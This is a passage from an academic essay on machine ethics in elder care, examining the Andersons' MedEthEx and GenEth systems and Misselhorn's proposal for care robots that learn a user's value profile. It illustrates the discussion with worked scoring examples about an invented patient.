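Their first program was Jeremy, the utilitarian adviser. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) judge its theory by four standards. A moral theory should be consistent, give an answer in every case, be possible for people to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think utilitarianism can meet the first three, and that a machine might follow it better than a human, since it calculates exactly and favours nobody. But utilitarianism fails the fourth, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Misselhorn adds the practical worry that the person entering the numbers may not be impartial. For example, a son who wants to stop worrying about his mother will be tempted to enter a low figure for her annoyance.

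One way around this is to count only one person's welfare and measure it with instruments. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches a household robot that would do this. A wearable sensor would send it the user's heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would combine these with a medical questionnaire and pick the action with the highest expected benefit to her health and safety. If she seemed to be having a heart attack, it would call the emergency services and give her aspirin and oxygen. It would also mop the kitchen when she was least likely to walk across the wet floor. A Utilibot might detect that Mrs Brandt's blood pressure rises on choir days, but it could not measure what the singing means to her. Misselhorn also objects that the project does not address how collecting so much health data fits with the user's privacy.

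The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed a list of seven duties:

- fidelity: keep promises and agreements
- reparation: make up for wrongs
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve
- beneficence: do as much good as possible
- nonmaleficence: do as little harm as possible
- self-improvement: develop one's own talents

Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. If a care machine has promised Mrs Brandt to keep her refusals private, fidelity is a reason to stay silent, and nonmaleficence may be a reason to tell the nurse. Ross thought people settle such conflicts by intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets anyone rationalise what they already wanted to do by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest. A machine also has no moral intuition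 to consult, so it needs a principle for resolving conflicts. To find one, Anderson and colleagues borrowed Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person repeatedly adjusts general principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other.

### Learning from four cases

MedEthEx, their next program, learns to advise health workers on a single question, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program considers nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

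1. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and says which action is better.
2. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, duty by duty.
3. It then searches for lower bounds on these differences. The bounds must admit every case in which the ethicist preferred the action and exclude every case in which she preferred the alternative.

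In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection otherwise likely to kill him. Trying again to persuade him scores (+2, +2, −1) for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order, and accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2). The ethicists would accept his refusal. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives (−4, −4, +3).

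In another case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. Trying again to change his mind scores (+1, +1, −1) and accepting his refusal scores (−1, −1, +1). The ethicists say to try again, and the difference between the two sets of scores is (+2, +2, −2).

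These two judgments rule out a formula with fixed weights. Let h, b and a be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4b. The cancer case requires 2h + 2b > 2a, or 4h + 4b > 4a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, give this limit as one reason for using inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces explicit rules from positive and negative examples.

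In the other two training cases, one man refuses a drug for the symptoms of a passing virus because of false rumours, and another refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because he is depressed. The ethicists would accept the first refusal and challenge the second. From these four cases, MedEthEx derived the principle that a refusal should be challenged only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a large benefit.

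There are 18 possible cases, since the scales allow three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The principle gave the right answer in the 14 cases that the program had not seen. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in nine of the 18 cases the refusal is fully autonomous and the right answer is always to accept it. The right answers also came from only three people, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist. Still, nobody had written the principle into the program, and Misselhorn reports that the Andersons think nobody had stated it before.

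MedEthEx would advise Mrs Brandt's nurse to accept her refusal, even if her life were in danger, because the refusal counts as fully autonomous. This means that she understands her situation well enough, nobody is pressuring her, and no pain, medication or irrational fear is distorting her choice.

### A robot that fetches the nurse

The Andersons' next system, EthEl, acts on its own, reminding people to take their medicine and telling somebody if they don't. The Andersons also put their approach into a Nao, a small humanoid robot that can walk up to a patient, bring the medicine and notify a nurse. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the robot's scores are based on what a human overseer enters, which is when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine could do, and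 how many hours each effect takes. The program then adjusts the scores as the hours pass. Misselhorn sees this as an improvement on devices that call the doctor after every third refusal, because the robot doesn't respond to a missed vitamin as it would to a missed dose of insulin.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a robot, EthEl, at work in an assisted living facility. It reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. EthEl accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. When EthEl reminds him again, he will soon be in a lot of pain if he doesn't take the medicine, but he ignores the reminder. EthEl explains the problem, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse. It then returns to its charger, because its duties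 include maintaining itself.

### The medication principle

MedEthEx started with fixed duties and scales, but the Andersons' later program GenEth builds both from an ethicist's answers. If the ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, GenEth flags the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to add a missing feature or use a finer scale.

GenEth needed only three cases to produce its principle for medication reminders. In the first, a patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it, and the ethicist wants the machine to notify the overseer. In the second, the patient would lose only a little comfort, and the ethicist wants the machine not to notify anyone. GenEth suggested a duty to minimise benefit, because the better action produced less of it. The ethicist rejected this and named respect for autonomy as the missing feature. In the third, the medicine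 would remove debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist again wants the overseer notified. This contradicted the second case, which had the same scores, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit.

In the finished version, harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. A higher harm score means that the action does more to prevent harm. If Δ is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, then notifying is preferable if

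- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

The test for whether silence is preferable reverses the order of subtraction and uses the same bounds. The table lists the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| What the medicine would do | Notify | Do not notify | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a little comfort | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | (0, +2, −2) | Silence |
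| Remove severe symptoms | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | (0, +4, −2) | Report |
| Prevent harm | (+1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, +1) | (+2, 0, −2) | Report |

In the comfort case, no clause supports notifying, because the harm difference of 0 is below 1, the benefit difference of 2 is below 3, and the autonomy difference of −2 is below −1. The reverse difference, (0, −2, +2), satisfies the combined clause, so the machine stays silent. In the harm case, the harm difference of 2 satisfies the harm clause. The reverse, (−2, 0, +2), satisfies no clause, because −2 is below even the combined clause's bound for harm. The machine therefore reports the refusal.

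### A harm difference of one

GenEth learned from all three cases in the table, so the principle handles them, as expected. It does worse with a case in between. Suppose that notifying would leave the patient no better or worse off, while silence would let some harm happen. Notifying then scores (0, 0, −1) and silence scores (−1, 0, +1). Subtracting silence's scores from notifying's gives (+1, 0, −2), and the harm clause makes notifying preferable. Subtracting the other way gives (−1, 0, +2), and the combined clause makes silence preferable, so each action ranks above the other. The same contradiction occurs when the benefit difference is exactly three.

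The learning method is a more likely explanation for the bounds than a misprint, since Misselhorn gives the same bounds. GenEth raises each bound only until it excludes the cases it must exclude. In the training cases, the two actions have mirrored scores, +1 against −1 or +2 against −2, so every difference is an even number. The program therefore only had to raise the bound to −1 to exclude a harm difference of −2, and it had no training case with a difference of −1 to learn from.

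The Andersons let the machine do either of two actions that rank equally, so the result could charitably be read as a tie. On that reading, the machine could choose the more harmful of two actions even when nothing counts in its favour. Suppose two actions are equal in benefit and autonomy, but one is a single degree better at preventing harm. The differences are (+1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and each satisfies some clause, so the two actions would count as tied.

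An ethicist could repair this by entering one more case. If she wanted a report at a harm difference of one, GenEth could raise the combined clause's bound for harm from −1 to 0, and both problems with harm would disappear. The Andersons call the program's answers to untested cases provisional, and it helps that anyone can find the gap by working through the principle on paper. Leaving the gap in a working robot would still be bad, because if the harm score worsens hour by hour after a missed dose, the difference may reach one just when the robot has to decide whether to call somebody.

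### What the principle puts first

The harm clause leaves out autonomy. If notifying is at least two degrees better at preventing harm, the machine reports the refusal whatever the autonomy score, even on a scale that runs to a hundred. The benefit clause works the same way for large benefits. So the principle ranks preventing serious harm and providing large benefits above autonomy, and autonomy above small benefits. This ranking is a substantive moral view that many people hold.

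The harm scale has only one degree in each direction, so swollen ankles and a heart attack can both score −1. The autonomy scale does not distinguish Mrs Brandt's informed refusal from a confused one, although that difference decides half the cases in MedEthEx. As a result, the Andersons' two principles can treat her refusal on Thursday differently. One advises her nurse to accept it, and the other has the machine report it to the nurse.

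The Andersons could answer that reporting a refusal is compatible with respecting it. A report doesn't force Mrs Brandt to take her medication, and the nurse who receives it can still leave her alone. That is probably enough on a ward, where staff already know who takes what. At home, however, Mrs Brandt may object to the report itself, and her objection has no effect once the scores show sufficient harm.

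Much also depends on who fills in the form. The machine reports a skipped water tablet if the overseer has entered it as a cause of harm, but not if he has entered it as a small loss of comfort. For a single missed dose, either entry could be reasonable. The doctor or nurse who sets up the machine may therefore settle a moral question long before the patient skips a tablet, perhaps without realising it.

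### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal for testing machine intelligence. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 percent) matched the program's. There was no question on which a majority disagreed with the program.

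About 60 percent of the questions were cases on which GenEth had trained, so the test partly measured memory. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent, disagreeing on three, three, four and seven questions. The ethicist who disagreed most did so on a quarter of the 28 questions, so GenEth might well have learned different principles from that person. No patients took the test, so it doesn't show whether they would accept the answers.

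The ethicists disagreed most about whether to press a patient who has refused treatment to reconsider. The Andersons reply that people are less likely to use a machine for such a sensitive decision. But if a medicine dispenser beeps again an hour after Mrs Brandt has said no, the second reminder is also an attempt to change her mind, so the ethicists' disagreement can apply to a dispenser too.

### The authority of ethicists

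The Andersons defend their method by arguing that ethicists agree more often than it seems, because disputed cases get most of the attention. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think a machine should not make the decision. GenEth can help find these disagreements because it shows whether two people see different features in a case, judge them present to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

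The claim about machines is plausible up to a point. Nobody has to decide how much patience a robot owes a rude patient after a long shift. But the disagreement over Mrs Brandt's tablet is about her heart and her right to run her own life, so it stays much the same whether a nurse or a robot brings it to her.

Misselhorn asks how many ethicists it takes to make a consensus and what sets them apart from ordinary people. Ethicists are probably better than most people at spotting inconsistent judgments and knowing which arguments have failed before. But she also doubts their authority because of the burdens of judgment, and that doubt is harder to answer, because expertise doesn't confer authority. Mrs Brandt's cardiologist knows far more about her heart than she does, but still has no right to make her take the tablet.

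The Andersons can fairly reply that somebody must set up the machine before anyone switches it on, and that ethicists who publish their cases and reasons are a better choice than a product manager who copies a competitor's settings. An explicit principle also lets the machine cite the clause behind a decision and the case that clause is based on, so Mrs Brandt would at least know what to argue with. These are good reasons to let ethicists propose the default settings, but much weaker reasons to stop her from changing them.

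### Too few values, one rule for everyone

Misselhorn also thinks that harm, benefit and autonomy are too crude. They don't separate physical health from psychological wellbeing. It's unclear whether dignity, self-esteem, company, play, privacy and intimacy fit under them, or whether anyone can score such things and offset them against each other. The medication principle also lacks some of Ross's duties. If the machine promised Mrs Brandt on Monday to keep her refusals private, the principle gives that promise no score on Thursday. Fairness is missing too, although the Andersons care about it. In Scientific American, they imagine a robot that gives the television remote to one resident because another watched her own favourite show the day before.

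This objection applies more to the published principle than to the method behind it. GenEth can add duties when a case requires them. For example, when the ethicist considered a patient who doesn't respond to the reminder, she wanted a report even though the benefit at stake was small. The program then added a duty to maintain interaction. A later version for the Nao robot weighs seven duties, including one to honour commitments.

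However, each added duty makes the principle harder to check, and the problem at a harm difference of one arose with only three duties. If each duty is scored from −2 to +2, the difference between two actions on that duty can take nine values. Three duties therefore give 9³ = 729 combinations, and seven give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. A short principle can cover them all, but a handful of training cases will leave nearly all of them unexamined.

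Misselhorn's remaining objection is that the principle is rigid. Two women with the same illness might refuse the same tablet. One worries about her heart and would be glad if the nurse rang, while the other would be furious. The Andersons allow a machine to ask its user for some of the scores, so the women's scores for benefit or autonomy might differ. But the harm clause doesn't depend on either score, and if it applies, the second woman can't prevent the report by explaining how much her privacy means to her.

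### Public opinion and a different teacher

In 2020 Awad and colleagues, including both Andersons, proposed combining ethical principles with public opinion. As Misselhorn describes it, they would use crowdsourced data to give the public's view some weight, which could correct ethicists whose intuitions differ from everyone else's. Misselhorn replies that the proposal would only make paternalism in care a matter of "expert opinion plus majority view".

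She is right about the tablet, since Mrs Brandt's neighbours have no better claim than the ethicists to decide for her. Public opinion should count for more where people share the consequences. The proposal was meant to guide public policy, and a city that buys a thousand dispensers has to choose a default setting for all of them. A survey seems a reasonable way to help choose that default, provided each user can change it afterwards.

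Misselhorn concludes that the Andersons' method rules out a machine that adapts to each user's value profile, a record of which values the user holds and how she ranks them. This is true of the method as the Andersons use it, but the learning program itself would work with anyone's answers. Suppose Mrs Brandt took the ethicist's place and answered "stay silent" in all three medication cases. The single clause Δautonomy ≥ −1 would then fit her answers. A machine that followed it would never report a refusal when reporting scored two degrees worse on autonomy than silence, however much harm it expected. Her nurse might find that alarming, and so might Mrs Brandt if somebody showed her what her answers had taught the machine to do in an emergency.

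## Can the machine follow the moral values of the person it cares for?

In Misselhorn's own proposal, Mrs Brandt would train the machine, a job the Andersons gave to an ethicist. She would work through a set of scenarios, and the machine would learn from her choices how much she cares about health, privacy and other values. It would then apply this value profile in situations nobody had asked her about. Misselhorn calls such a machine a moral avatar, meaning a representation or extension of its user's moral character. She thinks it might protect a person's autonomy better than relatives or human carers do, since they may be tempted to impose their own views. She intends it for people who can still make fundamental decisions, so it would not suit everyone with dementia.

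### From capabilities to a value profile

The machine starts with a fixed framework of values, which Misselhorn takes from the capabilities approach. This approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. Income and satisfaction are poor substitutes for this. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the person fasting could eat if she wanted to. Applied to care, the approach suggests keeping good health possible for Mrs Brandt, rather than making her healthy. Misselhorn's examples of capabilities include life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form a conception of the good. For simplicity, she calls them all moral values.

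The rest of the design goes as follows:

1. Researchers interview older people or hold focus groups to find out which of these values matter to them in care, and what they mean by them. Misselhorn thinks younger people can't easily anticipate the answers, because priorities change with age.
2. Researchers write scenarios from daily care in which the values conflict.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into something a machine can process.
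4. The user goes through the scenarios at home and chooses what the machine should do. The machine infers her value profile from her choices.
5. The machine applies the profile to new cases. The user can tell it whether it decided well, and it corrects the profile.
6. The user can override any decision at any time.

Nobody seems to have built this machine. Misselhorn wrote in 2019 that the approach had not yet become reality, and she still presented it as a proposal in 2024. Developers can prompt a language model with a description of someone's outlook, but this skips most of the steps above. Researchers have tested some related ideas, mostly in surveys and simulations.

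One objection is that a person who delegates moral decisions gives up part of her moral autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where its user can't, and that the user exercises moral judgment when she answers the scenarios. This is convincing when Mrs Brandt is asleep in her armchair, but less so when she is awake and the machine chooses how firmly to remind her about a tablet. Misselhorn also considers letting users steer the machine by remote control, which would leave every decision to them, but a user can't steer a machine into reminding her of something she is about to forget.

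### Forty minutes without moving

An invented example shows what a value profile might do. One afternoon, Mrs Brandt has not moved for 40 minutes. She may be asleep, absorbed in a book or unconscious. The machine can wait, ask aloud whether she is all right, or call her daughter. Suppose its designers score the three actions like this, from −2 to +2:

| Action | Health | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
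| Wait | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Ask aloud | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Call her daughter | +2 | −2 | −2 |

Misselhorn gives no formula for combining values. The simplest is a weighted sum, in which the machine multiplies each score by the weight that Mrs Brandt gives to the value and adds up the results. Her profile then consists of three weights that add up to 1. Three possible profiles lead to these totals:

| Weights (health, autonomy, privacy) | Wait | Ask aloud | Call | Decision |
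|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Wait |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Call |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Wait |

In the last row, health counts for as much as autonomy and privacy together, and the machine still leaves her alone, but by a margin of only 0.1. If the true weight of health is more than 0.02 higher, and that of autonomy lower by the same amount, the machine should have asked aloud. If the error is more than 0.1, it should have called her daughter. A questionnaire is unlikely to measure how much a person values autonomy to the nearest hundredth.

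A single answer reveals very little about the weights. If h, a and p stand for the weights of health, autonomy and privacy, waiting beats asking when

−h + 2a + p > h − a, which is the same as 3a + p > 2h.

The profiles in the top and bottom rows both satisfy this, so the machine can't tell them apart if Mrs Brandt says "wait" in this scenario. But the difference matters if a sensor shows that she is lying on the bathroom floor and waiting therefore scores −2 for health. The machine would speak to her if it used the weights in the bottom row, but with those in the top row it would keep waiting, which is surely not what she meant when she said she liked her peace and quiet. With the top row's weights, asking would become the better choice only if waiting scored below −9 for health, and the scale ends at −2.

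More scenarios would help, especially if the machine picks each question to learn as much as possible from the answer, a technique called active learning. But *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the technique's success depends on what the designers assume about a person's preferences and on how much her answers vary. If the designers wrongly assume that she decides by adding up weighted scores, the machine may choose its questions badly.

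Mrs Brandt also controls only the weights in the calculation. Somebody else decided that a spoken question reduces her autonomy by one point. A designer who thought it had no effect on her autonomy would enter 0, and asking would then score 0.5 in the bottom row and win easily. The scores also leave out the best reason for asking, which is that she may answer. If she says she is reading, the machine can leave her alone, and if she doesn't reply, it has a much better reason to call. A machine that treats the three actions as alternatives may never learn whether she would reply.

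### One scale for health and privacy

A weighted sum assumes that a gain in health can make up for a loss of privacy at a fixed rate, which many value pluralists deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that values are called incommensurable if they cannot be reduced to a common measure. The philosopher Ruth Chang wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that there is "no meterstick of human values".

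Values can be compared even if they lack a common measure. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, defend this view with an argument from Chang. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so it makes sense to compare a sculptor with a composer. Similarly, most people would give up a moment's privacy to survive a stroke, even if they couldn't say how many such moments their life was worth.

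The harder cases are those in which neither option seems better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the small improvement test, which checks whether two such options are equally good. Suppose Mrs Brandt has thought calmly about what the machine should do after 40 minutes, and she prefers neither a call to her daughter nor another hour of peace. If the two were equally good, even a slight improvement to one of them would decide the matter. So the machine offers a slightly better call, one that leaves out which room she is in. If she still has no preference, the two options were not equal. Wang calls such options incommensurable, while Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, says they are "on a par". A weighted sum can't represent this relation, because two totals are either equal or one is higher.

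A defender of the sum could reply that the weights don't have to measure anything. They may just be the numbers that best reproduce Mrs Brandt's choices, and the machine has to do something after 40 minutes anyway. This reply is good if she has a settled preference between every two options. If she doesn't, as Wang points out, her choice could mean that she preferred the option, that she picked it arbitrarily, or that she talked herself into it on the spot. The machine records the same choice in each case, so it may treat an arbitrary choice as a firm moral view.

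The fixed rate is doubtful even if she always has a preference. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that a first car may be very useful to a person while a tenth makes hardly any difference, and privacy may work in a similar way. An hour alone means more to someone who is watched all day than to someone who sees nobody. The sum also fits the capabilities approach badly. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum treats capabilities as separate entitlements, each of which everyone should have up to a minimum level. She denies that a large amount of one can make up for too little of another.

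### Rankings, thresholds and close calls

The machine can avoid exchange rates by ranking the values strictly, so that it acts on the most important one and uses the others only to break ties. In the armchair case, it would wait if Mrs Brandt put autonomy or privacy first, and call her daughter if Mrs Brandt put health first. It wouldn't ask aloud under any of the six possible rankings, because a spoken question isn't the best action for any single value. A strict ranking therefore excludes the compromise that many people would consider the most sensible option.

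Thresholds work better than weights here. For example, the machine could rule out every action that scores below 0 for health, then choose the remaining action with the highest autonomy score. Under this rule, it would ask aloud. The rule is close to Nussbaum's idea of a minimum, and Mrs Brandt could give it to the machine in plain words: "If I haven't moved for 40 minutes, speak to me before you ring anyone." The threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens between the thirty-ninth minute and the fortieth. But if it is wrong, she can see which number to change, which is much harder with a weight of 0.48.

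The machine could also let its user decide close cases, and Wang suggests how it might recognise them. It would hold several slightly different sets of weights and act only if they all favoured the same action. Suppose privacy has a weight of 0.2, but it is unclear how to divide the rest between health and autonomy. With 0.5 for health the machine would wait, with 0.55 it would ask aloud, and with 0.65 it would call the user's daughter. The case is close because these sets favour different actions. If every plausible set gave autonomy about 0.6, they would all favour waiting. Wang presents this only as a concept and doesn't test whether it is practical. Somebody would also have to decide how much the sets may differ, and a machine with widely different sets would keep asking its user to decide.

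Disagreement between the sets can mean that the machine knows too little about Mrs Brandt, or that she finds the choice hard herself. Wang distinguishes the first case, uncertainty, from the second, incommensurability. Either would be a reason to consult her, but asking her about more scenarios would help only with uncertainty.

In the armchair case, the machine can hand the decision back to Mrs Brandt only by asking aloud, which is one of the three actions it was trying to choose between. She also can't use the override while she is asleep or unconscious, and she can't take back a call that her daughter has already answered. The machine could announce that it will ring in two minutes unless she objects, but the announcement would wake her too.

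Mrs Brandt could avoid most of this by deciding in advance. Chang thinks people shouldn't settle hard choices by flipping a coin, and wants machines to recognise these choices so that humans can make them. In Chang's view, a person can create a reason for an option by committing to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that robots lack this power, and they doubt that humans are well placed to use it on their behalf beforehand. Their doubt is reasonable for unforeseen situations, but Mrs Brandt spends long afternoons in her armchair every week, so she can decide beforehand what the machine should do about them.

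### Trading off values at run time

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, had already proposed a machine that adapts to its user's values five years before Misselhorn's article on moral avatars. They wanted robots to make trade-offs between values while in use, and objected to leaving all of these trade-offs to designers. They distinguish intrinsic values, which are the goals of care, from extrinsic values, which concern how a person wants others to treat her during care. When a robot helps with a bath, for example, safety and hygiene are intrinsic, while quietness and independence are extrinsic. Designers build in the intrinsic values. The robot keeps a ranked list of the extrinsic ones for each patient, and updates it by asking the patient or her guardian, listening to what they volunteer, conferring with other carers and checking its own record.

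In one of their scenarios, a patient has overslept and is getting out of bed half-dressed when the robot arrives with her medicine. If she ranks privacy first, the robot knocks. It also knocks if she ranks independence first, since fetching a human carer would intrude on her independence. If she ranks social connectedness first, privacy low and dignity last, it enters without knocking.

The last version shows a danger of general rankings. A woman may love unexpected visitors and still not want anyone to see her in her underwear. Patients can also rank autonomy and consent, so a robot could treat a low ranking as permission to act without her consent. Which values are fixed and which are adjustable also seems to depend on the task. Poulsen and Burmeister count privacy as intrinsic to bathing, but the patient may rank it low when the robot delivers her medicine.

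They tried out the idea on paper with four experts and then in an online survey, which 50 of the 102 respondents completed. When the robot put privacy first, 45 of the 50 felt it had treated them as they wanted. When it put social connectedness first, 38 did. When it put dignity first in another scenario, only 20 thought it had behaved appropriately, though 35 said they would trust its decision. Respondents were told which value they were supposed to hold, so the survey can't show whether a robot would find out their real values. Only 12 of those who finished were between 50 and 79 years old.

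Two thirds of the survey respondents said that they would need to understand how the robot makes its decisions, and 82 percent wanted to be able to change how it does so. Poulsen and Burmeister also want to give the robot a functional form of consciousness, using software based on a theory of how the human mind works. They admit that patients could probably neither examine nor change the way such a robot makes ethical decisions, so a plain ranked list would suit the respondents better.

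In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that looks after an elderly person and has an adjustable character. They take the idea of an adjustable character from virtue ethics, which explains right action by what a person of good character would do. In the armchair case, a cautious robot might speak up after 40 minutes, while a reserved one might leave Mrs Brandt in peace for longer. Ramanayake and Nallur also consulted ethicists.

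This is progress over a survey, because software had to choose the actions. It shows that a machine can behave differently when somebody adjusts its character. It leaves open whether a machine can work out which character an older person would want, a question ethicists can't answer for her. No trial with older people seems to have followed.

### When the answers change

A value profile is useful only if the answers it is based on stay stable over time. Two studies tested this with a different moral question, asking participants which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The studies repeated some pairs over about two weeks, in changing order, so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

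In the larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 52 people answered at least 300 questions each. Their answers were almost perfectly stable on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on the controversial pairs they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five people never changed an answer to a repeated pair. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since people took longer over the unusual answers and went back less than 2 percent of the time when a window asked them to confirm.

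In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers then trained simple models to predict each person's choices. For people whose answers and apparent decision methods were both unstable, the models' error rate was 5 to 16 percent higher than for stable people, and it grew over time.

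Both teams describe a person's choices with a weighted sum much like Mrs Brandt's. They assume that the chance of choosing option A over option B depends on how far apart their totals are:

ln (chance of A / chance of B) = total for A − total for B.

With the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, waiting scores 1.6 higher than asking, so Mrs Brandt would choose it about 83 percent of the time. With 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it scores only 0.1 higher, and she would choose it about 52 percent of the time. The exact percentages depend on the scale of these invented weights, but the pattern matches Boerstler and colleagues' finding that people changed their minds most when the two patients' totals were close. A machine is therefore most likely to get inconsistent answers when the options score closely, which is also when the weights need to be most precise.

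Neither study shows how people act when the choice is their own, because the participants made hypothetical decisions about which stranger should get a kidney. Mrs Brandt knows far more about her own afternoons, so her answers might be more stable, but they might also change after her first bad fall. Misselhorn mentions a reviewer's related concern that people may judge a scenario differently if it is about themselves rather than somebody else, and she treats this as a question for research.

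The wording of a scenario can also mislead people by including facts that the machine wouldn't have. If the scenario describes the person as reading quietly, she will want the machine to wait, and if it describes her as having had a stroke, she will want it to call. At home, the machine's sensors can't distinguish the two. A fair scenario would include only what the sensors would detect.

Changes of mind are hard to handle because only some of them matter. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. They argue that a machine should follow a real change in someone's moral views and ignore the effects of tiredness, but they concede that choices alone don't reveal the difference. Suppose Mrs Brandt has a headache and snaps at the machine for speaking to her. If it adjusts the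 weights each time she overrides it, her overrides on one bad afternoon could determine what it does after a fall in March. If it hardly ever adjusts them, it may spend months following the values she held before her fall.

The machine could ask Mrs Brandt which it is, but two of Poulsen and Burmeister's experts expected problems with this. The computer scientist thought that a robot that constantly checked its understanding of a patient's values might become "insufferable". A reasonable compromise would be for the machine to record several overrides and then propose a specific change, such as waiting an hour instead of 40 minutes. Mrs Brandt could accept or refuse the change, and she would know what the machine had learned.

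Mrs Brandt's current decision also has to count for more than her profile. Misselhorn says that users must be able to override decisions that don't match their value profile, but they need to be able to override decisions that do match it as well. If Mrs Brandt has always valued privacy but today wants her daughter to know everything, an avatar that followed her profile would put her old views ahead of her current wishes.

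### Wishes shaped by bad circumstances

Following a person's values is less attractive if poverty or neglect has shaped them. Misselhorn discusses such adaptive preferences with older people and also relies on the list of capabilities, which sets out what people need for wellbeing whether or not they have learned to live without it. For example, a woman who has come to believe that her health isn't worth anyone's trouble is still entitled to health care.

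The list can only help if it affects what the machine does. If a user can set the weight of health to zero, including health in the framework changes nothing. A designer could impose a minimum weight, but this fixed limit would apply equally to a woman who despises herself and to one who has calmly decided that she is old enough to take risks, because their profiles would show the same weights.

Varying the circumstances in the scenarios might reveal more. If Mrs Brandt says that the machine should never call anybody, it could ask whether she would feel differently if a paid night service came instead of her daughter. If she would, her answer reflected concern for her daughter's sleep more than a view about her own health. That concern may be ordinary kindness or may come from a belief that she is a burden, and a conversation with someone she trusts would be a better way to find out than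 another scenario. Either way, a night service would let her have what she wants, while adjusting the weights would not.

Learning from behaviour can make adaptive preferences worse. A widower whose friends have died or moved away might turn down the machine's first few suggestions to phone someone because he can't think of anyone to phone. The machine would then infer that company matters little to him and stop suggesting it. After a year without company, his behaviour would fit the machine's profile of him. A machine that treated company as a capability would keep looking for real opportunities for him to meet people, such as a lunch club with transport, and let him decide whether to go.

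### What the machine must watch in order to learn

Learning from behaviour also intrudes on privacy. Misselhorn accepts that a long series of scenarios is cumbersome, but sees an advantage in it, because a machine that inferred a person's values by observing her might violate some of them. Mrs Brandt may strongly object to anyone recording when she sleeps, but the machine would have to record it for weeks to discover this from her reactions. In her 2019 article, Misselhorn was more open to observation and suggested that emotion-recognition software might one day detect users' responses to the scenarios. That would collect more intimate data than a tick on a screen, and the software could misclassify a tired face as disapproving.

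The machine should therefore ask about privacy before it starts learning anything else, and learn by observing her only if she agrees. Even then, every override gives the machine information about her, so a user who wants to keep her views to herself has to put up with its mistakes unless she can override it without leaving a record.

The finished profile is sensitive too. A file showing that Mrs Brandt gives health a weight of 0.2 could interest an insurer, and her daughter might use it in an argument about whether she should still live alone. Mrs Brandt could keep the file on the machine and, as Misselhorn suggests some users might, refuse to connect the machine to the internet. She would then need to decide whether to give it a telephone line, because without one it could not call anyone, even when her profile required it.

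## Can conflicting norms be written as rules that people can check?

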